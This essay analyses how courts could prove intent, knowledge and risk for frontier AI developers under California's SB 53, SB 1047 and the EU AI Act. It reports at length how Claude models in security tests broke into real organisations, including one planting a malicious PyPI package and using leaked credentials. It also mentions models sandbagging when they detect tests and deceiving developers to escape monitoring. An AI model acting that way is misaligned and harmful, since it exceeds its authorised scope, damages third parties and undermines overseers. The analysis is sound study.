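Theft requires intent, which makes it hard to judge whether a model's conduct would be theft if a human had done it. For example, an unsupervised model might lose $2 billion of a pension fund's money by transferring it out in the mistaken belief that the accounts contain test data. A human who made the same transfers under the same honest mistake would lack the intent required for theft, while a human who meant to steal the money would have it. SB 53 doesn't specify whether the hypothetical human shares the model's mistaken belief.

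The word "conduct" leaves unclear whether the model's state of mind matters. In everyday English it means behaviour, which suggests comparing only outward acts. The *Model Penal Code* defines it as an act "and its accompanying state of mind", which would include the model's state of mind, if it has one, in the comparison. California's courts aren't bound by that definition. They could make the clause workable by adopting Ayres and Balkin's presumption and treating the model as intending whatever was foreseeable, but the legislature could have written that presumption into the law.

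The problem is smaller for cyberattacks, which the clause lists separately from the human crimes, although the statute doesn't define "cyberattack". The problem may grow for everything else. O'Keefe notes that future agents may copy themselves, delegate work to the copies and deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury would struggle to picture a human doing the same.

### Anthropic's four incidents

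In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

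The models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company and stopped once it concluded that its target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it failed to abort its task. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security firm's database.

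The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization. Anthropic set up a simulated break-in and told its models they were offline, which suggests it did not intend them to enter real systems. Knowledge looks as hard to prove as intent. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, knew about the open connection until the July review. This is plausible, though a prosecutor would want to check it against internal messages.

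Recklessness would be easier to prove. Anthropic deliberately ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and it had already seen milder versions of the same behaviour. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5 and chosen the one trained without certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Staff found that version more usable, though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls the choice a mistake. However, the difference in test results was within the normal variation between training runs, so it is poor evidence that anyone consciously disregarded a *substantial* risk. Running models without safeguards is also standard in such tests, which Anthropic describes as safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The case would therefore depend on what people thought about the containment. If a tester had written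 in March that the machines could reach the internet, and a manager had ignored it, the prosecutor would have a real case for recklessness.

Negligence is the easiest level of fault to argue. Anthropic lists precautions that might have prevented the incidents, including checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time. TechSpot reported that the company also conceded a "failure of operational security". These statements could help an organisation suing for its losses. It is much less clear whether the lapse was the gross deviation from reasonable care that criminal negligence requires.

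In its second account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic finds the *models* reckless, meaning that they tend to keep working on a task even when this could lead to harm. This describes a tendency in behaviour, whereas legal recklessness requires someone to be aware of a particular risk and disregard it.

In July Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 had believed it was in a simulation, because its written reasoning repeatedly said so. In September Anthropic said that it was no longer confident of this and should not have relied only on the model's stated beliefs. Its researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment in about 1 percent of its actions. The researchers also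 replayed the moment when the model was about to commit to the PyPI plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the internet was real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it continued with the plan about as often as before. When a line of output stated outright that the host was on the live internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route.

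Researchers can copy a model and return it to the moment of decision, which gives them better evidence of its intent than a prosecutor could ever have about a human defendant. Even with this evidence, Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. A court that made a model's state of mind an element of an offence would face the same disagreement.

A court can't convict the model on the finding of recklessness, or attribute that recklessness to the company as it would an employee's intent. The finding matters mainly for later tests. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, about 30 percent. A developer that has read those figures and runs another badly contained test would struggle to deny knowing the risk. Gervais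 and Nay make the same point about evidence of how persistently agents pursue goals.

### Leaving intent out

The Anthropic case shows why lawmakers might want to remove intent from safety duties altogether. The intrusions did the same damage regardless of what anyone intended, two companies shared responsibility for the tests, and a dispute over intent could take years. SB 53 largely removes it. The law's penalty clause names no mental element for failing to publish a document, report an incident or follow a safety framework, so the Attorney General needn't show why the developer failed.

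Enforcement without proof of intent is right for duties to file, report and test, but it can't work for every duty. Whether an employer's action counts as retaliation, for example, depends on the employer's reasons. A law that punished reasonable errors as heavily as lies would also make developers say as little as possible. SB 53's good-faith exemption reduces this problem.

Even where intent isn't needed to establish a breach, it should affect the size of the penalty. This is partly for fairness and partly for deterrence, because people who break a rule deliberately usually try to hide it. Suppose two developers each save $100,000 by failing to report an incident. One is disorganised and has a one in two chance of being caught. The other conceals the evidence and cuts its chance to one in twenty. By the earlier formula, the fine has to exceed $200,000 to deter the first and $2 million to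 deter the second, which is twice SB 53's maximum. Using intent this way is also less risky for the authority, because if it fails to prove concealment, it loses only the increase and keeps the basic penalty.

The EU's AI Act makes intent or negligence a factor in some fines and a condition of others. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, which reproduces the provision covering most businesses under the Act, lists "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among the factors relevant to a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, when it finds that they "intentionally or negligently" broke the rules. A provider of such a model that took all reasonable care should therefore avoid a fine even if it infringed the Act.

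Negligence is enough to meet the condition, so the Commission does not have to prove intent. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company could meet a similar condition even if its management did not know about the infringement. If the Commission proved negligence, it could impose a fine for a containment failure like Anthropic's, provided that the failure also breached one of the Act's duties. It could do little about such a failure if it had to prove intent.

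## Proving knowledge

A law that ignores intent can still depend on what a company knew. For example, New York's seventy-two-hour deadline for reporting an incident never starts for a developer that learns nothing about it.

### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and wilful blindness

A person has actual knowledge of a fact if she is aware of it. A tester who reads a log in which a model escapes from its test environment actually knows that it can escape. Constructive knowledge is what a person should have known, and the law treats her as knowing it even if she didn't. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), courts in American product liability cases treat sellers as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. On that basis, a developer that ran no tests could still have constructive knowledge that its model can escape.

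Wilful blindness covers people who take steps to avoid finding out. In the leading US case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer called Pentalpha bought a French company's deep fryer in Hong Kong and copied it, aware that a model made for sale outside the United States would carry no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying. He failed to find the French company's patent and cleared the design. The law required proof that Pentalpha knew about the patent, and there was no direct evidence that it did. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness was enough. According to the opinion, reproduced on FindLaw, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

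Both requirements are demanding. The lower court had accepted "deliberate indifference to a known risk", but the Supreme Court rejected that as too weak, because a person can know of a risk without thinking it likely, and can be indifferent without trying to stay ignorant. An AI manager who believes that a model can probably escape and cancels the test that would confirm it is wilfully blind, but one who puts the chance at one in ten and never orders a test probably isn't.

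### What a company knows

These definitions are harder to apply to companies. Suppose again that one employee knows an AI agent sometimes deletes files, another knows that a hospital has bought it, and neither knows both facts. Does the company know that it has sold a hospital an agent that deletes files?

The main authority for saying yes is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court decision about a bank that failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. On thirty-one occasions the customer handed a teller several cheques at once, each for less than the $10,000 reporting threshold but together worth more. The trial judge told the jury that if employee A knew one facet of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it for negligently maintaining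 poor internal communications. The appeals court upheld the instruction because large companies divide knowledge among their staff. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* points out that without a doctrine like this, managers could escape liability by separating employees so that none of them knew all the facts.

Diamantis (2019), in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, objects that having information is different from knowing what follows from it. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has enough information to work out whether she has five dollars, but she doesn't know until she adds up the amounts. He argues that courts applying the doctrine credit a company with every relevant inference from everything its staff know, a standard no person or company could meet. By that standard, an AI developer with millions of pages of test logs would "know" about almost any failure that somebody could later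 piece together from them.

Courts have applied the doctrine narrowly. *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) finds that they have generally refused to establish a guilty state of mind by combining what different employees innocently knew. Even the Bank of New England case included testimony that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once deliberately filed nothing because the man was "a good customer". When federal prosecutors charged the Californian utility PG&E over pipeline safety, the judge let them rely on the actions of all its employees to obtain the indictment, but later told the trial jury that it had to find a particular employee who had acted wilfully. In December 2025, two senior Justice Department officials also favoured a narrower approach, saying that prosecutors should generally pursue a company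 only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual.

The difficult case is a company that deliberately keeps its staff apart. Nyquist and colleagues expect courts to resist this tactic, but Diamantis thinks the doctrine of wilful blindness fits it badly, because an executive who stops the testers from talking to the sales team is keeping other people ignorant, not herself. He would replace the current doctrines with a sliding test of how much effort the company would have needed to put the information together, and how obvious the conclusion would have been to similar companies. This test seems to suit AI developers. If one meeting between testers and sales staff would have revealed the danger to the hospital, it is fair to say that the company knew. The effort needed is also shrinking, since a developer can have its own models read the logs.

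### Evidence that the developer holds

AI developers record far more about their products' dangers than most manufacturers do. They test models before release and keep logs of what the models did. Courts have long admitted internal safety reports to prove what a manufacturer knew, and *Operational Agency* treats AI logs and risk assessments as the modern equivalent. So the evidence often exists, but the developer has it, and outsiders can't easily request the results of tests they don't know about.

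The developer may also be entitled to withhold some evidence of what it knew. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, advise companies on how to bring red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) under this protection. They suggest two separate teams, one testing for business purposes and one working for outside lawyers on legal risks. They think courts would probably treat the second team's results as privileged, though no court had ruled on the question when they wrote.

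Privilege covers the report but not the facts in it, so opposing lawyers can still question an employee under oath about what the model can do, though they need to know what to ask. Eichen and colleagues also recommend showing the results to as few employees as possible and telling regulators little or nothing, because disclosing part of a report can forfeit the privilege for the rest. This is sensible legal advice, but following it would keep warnings from the people best placed to act on them.

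The closest real dispute concerns social media. In the D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Yvonne Williams examined messages in which Meta's researchers passed on advice from the company's lawyers to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use them. Williams ordered Meta to hand over the messages under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from advice that furthers a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause that the exception applied and didn't decide whether Meta had followed the advice. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

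That order is a weak precedent. The D.C. Court of Appeals let it stand in July 2026, but only because it saw no "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's (2026) summary. In May a federal magistrate judge had refused to apply the exception to Meta's communications with its lawyers about changing a slide deck, though he ordered the company to produce the original deck (Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026)). His approach seems better for AI cases because it leaves companies free to consult their lawyers and gives the other side the research as it stood before the lawyers saw it.

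Even complete test results can be ambiguous. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) notes that testing assumes a model will behave in use roughly as it does under test, but a model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform. A reassuring result could therefore mean that the model is harmless or that it hid an ability. Within two months of its first account, Anthropic revised its interpretation of what Mythos 5 had believed. Injured people may also struggle to find an expert to explain the results to a jury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) notes that many independent evaluators used to work for the leading developers and still rely on them for access to models.

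### Capability, weak safeguards and likely harm

"The company knew the model was dangerous" can mean that the company knew the model could write working attack code, knew its safeguards wouldn't stop a stranger from obtaining the code, or knew somebody was likely to use the code against a hospital.

Knowledge of a capability is the easiest to prove, because a test either produced working code or didn't. Knowledge that a safeguard is weak is harder to prove, because weakness is a matter of degree. Nearly every safeguard fails against a patient enough attacker, so a red-team report that records one success after four hundred hours could support either side. The likelihood of harm depends mostly on what criminals want and what else they could use, which no test of the model can show. An executive can therefore admit knowing about the capability and the weak safeguard and still say, perhaps honestly,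 that she didn't expect anyone to get hurt.

Constructive knowledge helps with this last point. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that public warnings from experts and companies' own acknowledgements of the danger tend to show that serious misuse is foreseeable. But it also describes foreseeability as a pliable idea that states may apply differently. A legislature that wants an enforceable duty would do better to tie it to a capability, for instance by requiring stronger safeguards once a developer knows that its model can write such code. The drawback is that developers mostly learn about capabilities from their own tests, which they can decide not to run.

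### Why it can pay not to look

If a duty begins when a company knows about a hazard, the company can avoid the duty by not looking. Lawyers sometimes come close to recommending this. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes published legal guidance that warns companies about engineers emailing their supervisors about possible design flaws, because the emails may later implicate the company in a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan finds the same incentive wherever people can sue over dangerous products. He worries about it especially for AI, because society relies on developers to discover what their models can do.

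Suppose a test costs $2 million and has a 10 percent chance of revealing a hazard that would cost $50 million to fix. The expected cost of testing is then $7 million, with $2 million for the test and an expected $5 million for the fix. If the developer is liable only for hazards it actually knew about, it avoids both this expected cost and liability by not testing.

Now suppose that "should have known" is enough for liability, and that an unfixed hazard has a 5 percent chance of causing $5 billion of harm. A developer that skips the test can expect to pay $25 million in damages (0.10 × 0.05 × $5 billion), which is $18 million more than it would expect to spend if it tested.

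The example assumes that the test never misses the hazard, that the fix always works, and that a reasonable developer would have run the test. It also assumes that victims always win and collect everything they are owed, and that the developer cares only about its expected costs and will release the model either way. If victims instead win less than 28 percent of the time, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to the model, ignorance is cheaper again. Ignorance is also cheaper if the developer has less than $1.4 billion to lose, because it can't pay out more than it has.

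The doctrine of wilful blindness wouldn't solve the problem, because it covers only people who almost know. It requires a "high probability" and deliberate action, but the chance in the example is 10 percent, and failing to order a test may not count as a deliberate action. A developer with a modest suspicion could therefore escape the doctrine while imposing $25 million of expected harm on other people to save itself $7 million.

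### Making ignorance expensive

The most direct remedy is a duty to test, which applies whatever the developer knows or suspects. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must eventually require frontier developers to investigate their risks and give independent parties the power to check that they do it properly. A skipped test is also fairly easy to prove. But in the example, under a rule of actual knowledge, the fine for skipping the test would have to exceed $7 million to deter the developer, even if it were certain to be caught. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million. A developer could also satisfy a loosely worded duty with a test designed to find nothing.

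Relying on constructive knowledge avoids the need to specify tests in advance, but it can still leave companies with a reason not to test. A company that tested thoroughly can cite its records as proof of care, but the same records show that it knew of the risk. Ramakrishnan warns that this can expose it to punitive damages, which courts add to punish especially bad conduct. Suppose that the fix in the example sometimes fails, and that when it does, the test record leads the jury to triple the award. Testing would then cost the company less than not testing only if the fix worked more than 76 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent without the tripling. Strict liability has a similar weakness, because evidence of culpability still tends to raise the award.

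Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for a developer that harms someone and either did not take reasonable measures to discover and disclose the incident or did not hire independent investigators. The developer would then be penalized for failing to find out about the incident, rather than for knowing about it. Extra damages would have no effect on a developer that the harm had already bankrupted, which is one reason he doubts that liability alone is enough.

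Record-keeping duties address the problem of the engineer's dangerous email by making a written risk assessment compulsory. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* recommends these duties, and its proposal would also let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors. The comparison is the more valuable part because a company's lawyers can make any single file sound reassuring, but courts could see if it was much thinner than its competitors' files.

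If a party has lost records, a court can sometimes draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the records would have hurt that party. For electronic records, the US federal rules allow this only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. A company whose chat system deletes everything after thirty days would usually avoid the inference, unless it left the system running on purpose after it expected a lawsuit. The inference also doesn't apply to a test that nobody ran. It works best alongside a record-keeping duty, because the company then can't claim it had no reason to keep the file.

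Protecting honest self-reports would remove one more reason for companies to stay silent. A legislature could provide that telling the regulator about a hazard doesn't forfeit privilege, and that the regulator can't use a promptly made report as its proof that the company knew. The protection should cover only the report, not the hazard. Otherwise a developer could report a serious flaw, release the model unchanged, and claim immunity for any harm that followed.

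### The objection from hindsight

A "should have known" standard makes it easy for a court to judge by hindsight. Once a model has helped someone shut down a power grid, the one test that would have revealed the danger looks obvious, even though the developer had to choose among thousands of possible tests. The problem is worse in a field without settled practice. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that norms around AI are still forming, that nobody fully understands the technology, and that judges without technical expertise could shape it in ways they didn't intend.

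These are fair worries, but courts don't have to reason backward from the accident. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, they look to expert opinion and industry standards when deciding what reasonable care required. A court can use dated documents to establish which tests other developers were running on the day of release and which dangers researchers had already described in print. If four of six developers had tested for the ability that caused the damage, the other two should have known to look. If nobody had imagined the danger, the developer should usually win.

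Developers' behaviour in court also suggests that the standard is workable. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which an AI developer answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it, and found none. Developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions.

Industry practice can't be the whole test, though, because every developer might neglect the same danger. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court considered tugboats that had lost their barges after missing a storm warning because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the court still held these owners liable, reasoning that an entire industry can lag behind what prudence requires. The same could easily happen with frontier AI developers, since they are few and racing one another. A court would then have to rely on outside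 experts to say what the companies should have tested.

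## Proving risk before harm occurs

A regulator with all of a developer's emails may be able to prove what the company knew. If the model has hurt nobody, the regulator may also have to prove that it was dangerous, and a danger that hasn't caused harm leaves little evidence. Suppose a developer releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster within a year. Ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the year passes without a disaster, and the company can cite that as proof that it was right.

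People use "risk" to mean at least five things, and each needs different evidence. Take a model that knows a lot about virology.

- The hazard is the thing that could do harm, here the model's knowledge of how to make a virus spread more easily.
- Capability is what the model can do with that knowledge, such as talking a biology graduate through the laboratory work. Testers can measure it.
- Probability is the chance that somebody gets this help and succeeds within a given period. It depends on how many people want to try, what equipment they have and how well the safeguards hold.
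- Severity is how much harm would follow, such as the number of deaths.
- Acceptability is whether the danger is worth bearing for the sake of the model's benefits. Evidence can inform that judgement but can't settle it.

The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the EU's definition of risk, which combines only the probability and severity of harm. A law against excessive risk therefore needs another word, such as "material", "unreasonable" or "acceptable", to indicate how much risk is too much.

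A court also has to distinguish the probability of a disaster from the probability that the claimant is right about that risk. The claimant has to persuade the court that the chance of a disaster was probably as large as the law requires, not that a disaster was more likely than not. Some drafters have set the required chance very high. New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as a narrower standard than California's. Read literally, the New York standard would exclude a 10 percent chance of killing thousands of people.

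### Three legal phrases

In the text published by AGORA, SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form, lawful federal activity, and harm done with other software if the model didn't materially contribute.

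The statute is exact about severity but vague about probability, because it doesn't define "material". A court could read the word as "more than trivial" or as something much stronger. The state could use dated test results and published warnings to prove foreseeability. It could prove expert-level help with a trial that compares novices working with and without the model, but it would have to check that the same instructions weren't already on the internet. Proving materiality would require expert witnesses willing to estimate a probability. The harm must also come from a single incident. A model that helped swindlers take $2,000 each from a million people would do $2 billion of damage, but probably not in one incident.

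SB 53 doesn't prohibit developers from creating catastrophic risk. A developer can release a very dangerous model and still comply if it publishes and follows its framework, reports incidents and tells the truth. California's Attorney General would need to prove the size of a risk mainly if a company had lied about it, or in some disputes over unreported incidents. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but it did not make this a legal duty.

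SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have limited the risk itself. Under the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from posing an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In judging care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with the plans of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A court can examine all four in documents without estimating the probability of harm.

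A separate clause, which didn't mention care, banned release if there was an unreasonable risk. A diligent developer that overlooked a danger could have met its duty of care and still broken the ban. To enforce the ban, the state would have had to prove the risk itself. The main fines, which for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, also required either actual harm or "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". An Attorney General who couldn't show imminence could still have asked a court for an injunction.

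The EU defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The definition sets no casualty figure. Karathanasis argues in *Fitting "Systemic Risks" into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* that "high-impact" and "significant impact" invite confusion between where a risk comes from and how far it extends. A court would look at user numbers, expert evidence on likely effects, and benchmark scores. The scores matter because a capability counts as high-impact if it matches or exceeds those of the most advanced models. In principle, a model could therefore stop meeting the definition because its competitors overtook it, even if it became no safer.

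The EU's voluntary code of practice fills some of the gaps. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, in words such as "moderate" if they prefer, and to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. They set the acceptable level themselves, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must do so in advance and so can't relax it just before a launch. An official who found that a company had exceeded its own limit wouldn't have to argue about what that limit should be.

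### The Hand formula

American negligence law has a formula for deciding when a risk is unreasonable. Judge Learned Hand set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A defendant should have taken a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident it would prevent, *P*, multiplied by the resulting loss, *L*. Hand had already decided the case of the tugboats without radios similarly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that Hand weighed the cost of a radio against that of the lost cargo.

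Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent a disaster costing $100 billion. The developer is negligent for skipping it if the probability of the disaster, *P*, is above 0.1 percent. The developer's expert says the probability was 0.01 percent, which makes the expected loss $10 million, so the developer was entitled to skip the safeguard. The state's expert says it was 1 percent, which makes the expected loss $1 billion, ten times the cost of the safeguard, so the developer was negligent. Neither expert has seen such a disaster, and the court has no record against which to check their estimates.

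A judge who finds the two experts equally credible might combine their estimates, but the result depends on the method. The ordinary average is 0.505 percent, so the developer should have paid for the safeguard. The geometric mean, a common choice for estimates that differ by powers of ten, is exactly 0.1 percent, where the formula gives no answer. If she instead applies the burden of proof, she sees an even chance that the true figure is above 0.1 percent. An even chance isn't enough, so the state loses, even though the safeguard was worth about five times its cost according to her ordinary average.

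The calculation also assumes that the safeguard always works. If it would stop only half of these disasters, the verdict changes at a probability of 0.2 percent instead, and the experts can also dispute what share the safeguard would stop.

But the experts' disagreement doesn't matter for many precautions. With $100 billion at stake, both would require any fully effective safeguard that costs less than $10 million, and neither would require one that costs more than $1 billion. The precautions Anthropic listed after its models' break-ins include checking every route to the internet before a security test, which would surely cost far less than $10 million. Delaying a major release by several months could easily cost an amount between the two figures, where the experts would disagree.

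### What a thousand clean tests prove

A developer accused of ignoring a risk will often produce its test results. Suppose its testers tried 1,000 times to get dangerous instructions from a model and failed every time. If the model gives way with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

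(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 percent.

A failure rate of 0.3 percent would produce about 30,000 failures in 10 million similar requests. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. The testers would need about 30 million clean trials to bring the upper bound on the rate down to one failure in 10 million uses. The state can't use the bound to prove the risk either, because it shows only that the tests haven't ruled failures out.

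Even the figure of 0.3 percent is optimistic, because trials on AI models are rarely independent. Testers often write a few dozen prompts and vary the wording. If the 1,000 attempts are 50 ideas with 20 variations each, and all variations of an idea succeed or fail together, the testers have only 50 independent trials. The upper bound then rises to about 5.8 percent, or about 580,000 failures in 10 million uses.

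The trials may also be unlike real use. Attackers search for requests that work rather than picking them at random, and they share what they find, so one successful phrasing can produce thousands of failures. Customers connect the model to tools that the testers never tried, and some models behave differently when they detect a test.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a more fundamental problem is the lack of a theory connecting a language model's behaviour on one request with its behaviour on the next. Physics provides such a theory for car crashes, where a smaller deceleration means a smaller force, so a car that survives a crash at 50 km/h will survive one at 30. The paper gives the example of a regulator who tests a talking toy with a list of requests in which all the dangerous ones happen to contain the word "help". A model that had learned to refuse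 anything containing "help" would get a perfect score, but would still answer a child who asked for bomb instructions without using that word.

They conclude that benchmarks can't give regulators the assurance that crash tests and drug trials do. They are right about reassuring results, though the contrast with drugs is less sharp than they suggest, since they accept that approved drugs have side effects nobody can explain. But if a model produces a working design for a weapon even once, that proves it can do so, without any theory of deep learning. Tests can also measure frequent failures fairly well. Tests are weakest at measuring rare failures, even though a single one may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

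### How well experts can estimate the risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far to put numbers on these dangers. It models nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies four quantities to get an expected loss in dollars per year: the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. The paper then estimates how each quantity would change if the attackers had an AI model that could solve particular benchmark tasks. In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss.

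Multiplying the four estimates also multiplies their errors, so if each is twice the true value, the total is sixteen times too high. For a scenario in which ransomware hits a small or medium-sized business, the researchers collected estimates from nine human experts and from a language model simulating five experts. The simulated experts' estimates of the probabilities of success were within 6 percent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold. The human experts also disagreed with one another far more about the quantities than about the probabilities, and no test of the model could settle that disagreement.

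Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, and a defence lawyer would certainly read that advice to the jury. They hope that published figures will at least help experts see where they disagree, and that regulators will eventually be able to set limits in terms of expected harm. Risk assessment in nuclear power went through a similar shift from qualitative to quantitative methods.

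Surveys of experts give bigger numbers but are harder to use in court. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. On average, the experts who rated "dangerous capabilities" saw a 21.5 percent chance that these would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were, and a 12 percent chance with "pragmatic" precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, far more than SB 53's definition requires.

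Saeri and colleagues say that many systems of risk governance would treat a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe over five years as intolerable. If the experts are even roughly right, governments hardly need a more precise figure before acting. But the study describes the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. It also notes that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, though with a stricter definition of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths. And the 21.5 percent covers all AI worldwide. A state suing one developer would have to show how much that company's model added to the risk, which the experts didn't estimate.

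### The evidence dilemma

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 shows the problem that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but also that regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". For catastrophic risks, the most convincing empirical evidence would be a catastrophe. He also criticised the bill for selecting models by cost and computing power rather than their "actual risks", which are much harder to prove. SB 53, which he signed a year later, still selects models by computing power.

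The EU code relies on the precautionary principle, which its signatories recognise as important where the data don't yet permit a complete assessment. The principle justifies acting on incomplete evidence, but it doesn't specify how much precaution a court should demand.

SB 53 addresses this problem by increasing the evidence available. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed.

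SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out much of the most useful evidence. Engineers in other industries learn about rare accidents from near misses, which are far more common. But the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model counts under the law only if it results in death or bodily injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in order to escape monitoring. Anthropic's four break-ins injured nobody, so the company probably wouldn't have had to report them. SB 1047 would have covered the theft or escape of a model's weights whenever it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and adding near misses to the definition would be a good start.

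### Whether an unmeasured risk can support a duty

This gives critics a strong case against legal duties that depend on the size of a risk. A duty to keep risk below some level can guide a company only if the company can tell how large its risk is. When competent experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, the company can't tell, and it will learn what the law required only when a court chooses between them. Fuller's King Rex likewise left his subjects unable to know the law in advance. Prosecutors and developers could each find an expert to support their side in a dispute over almost any release.

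Courts regularly judge whether someone acted reasonably without calculating the probability of harm. A jury deciding whether somebody drove too fast in fog, for example, considers what careful drivers do and how much trouble it would have been to slow down. The four considerations in SB 1047 would have let a court judge AI developers in much the same way. Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary standards, such as the US government's risk management framework for AI, may already carry some legal weight in such cases.

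Juries can judge breaches of some safety duties more easily than others. Releasing a frontier model, unlike driving in fog, is outside jurors' experience, but they could still recognise that a company had skipped a cheap and obvious precaution. If the state argues that the company should have delayed a release at a cost of several hundred million dollars, the jury has to consider how likely a disaster was.

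The other reply is that the law can tie duties to capability here, as it can when a duty depends on knowledge, so that courts don't have to consider the probability of harm. An official would have to prove only what the model did in a test and that a required safeguard was missing.

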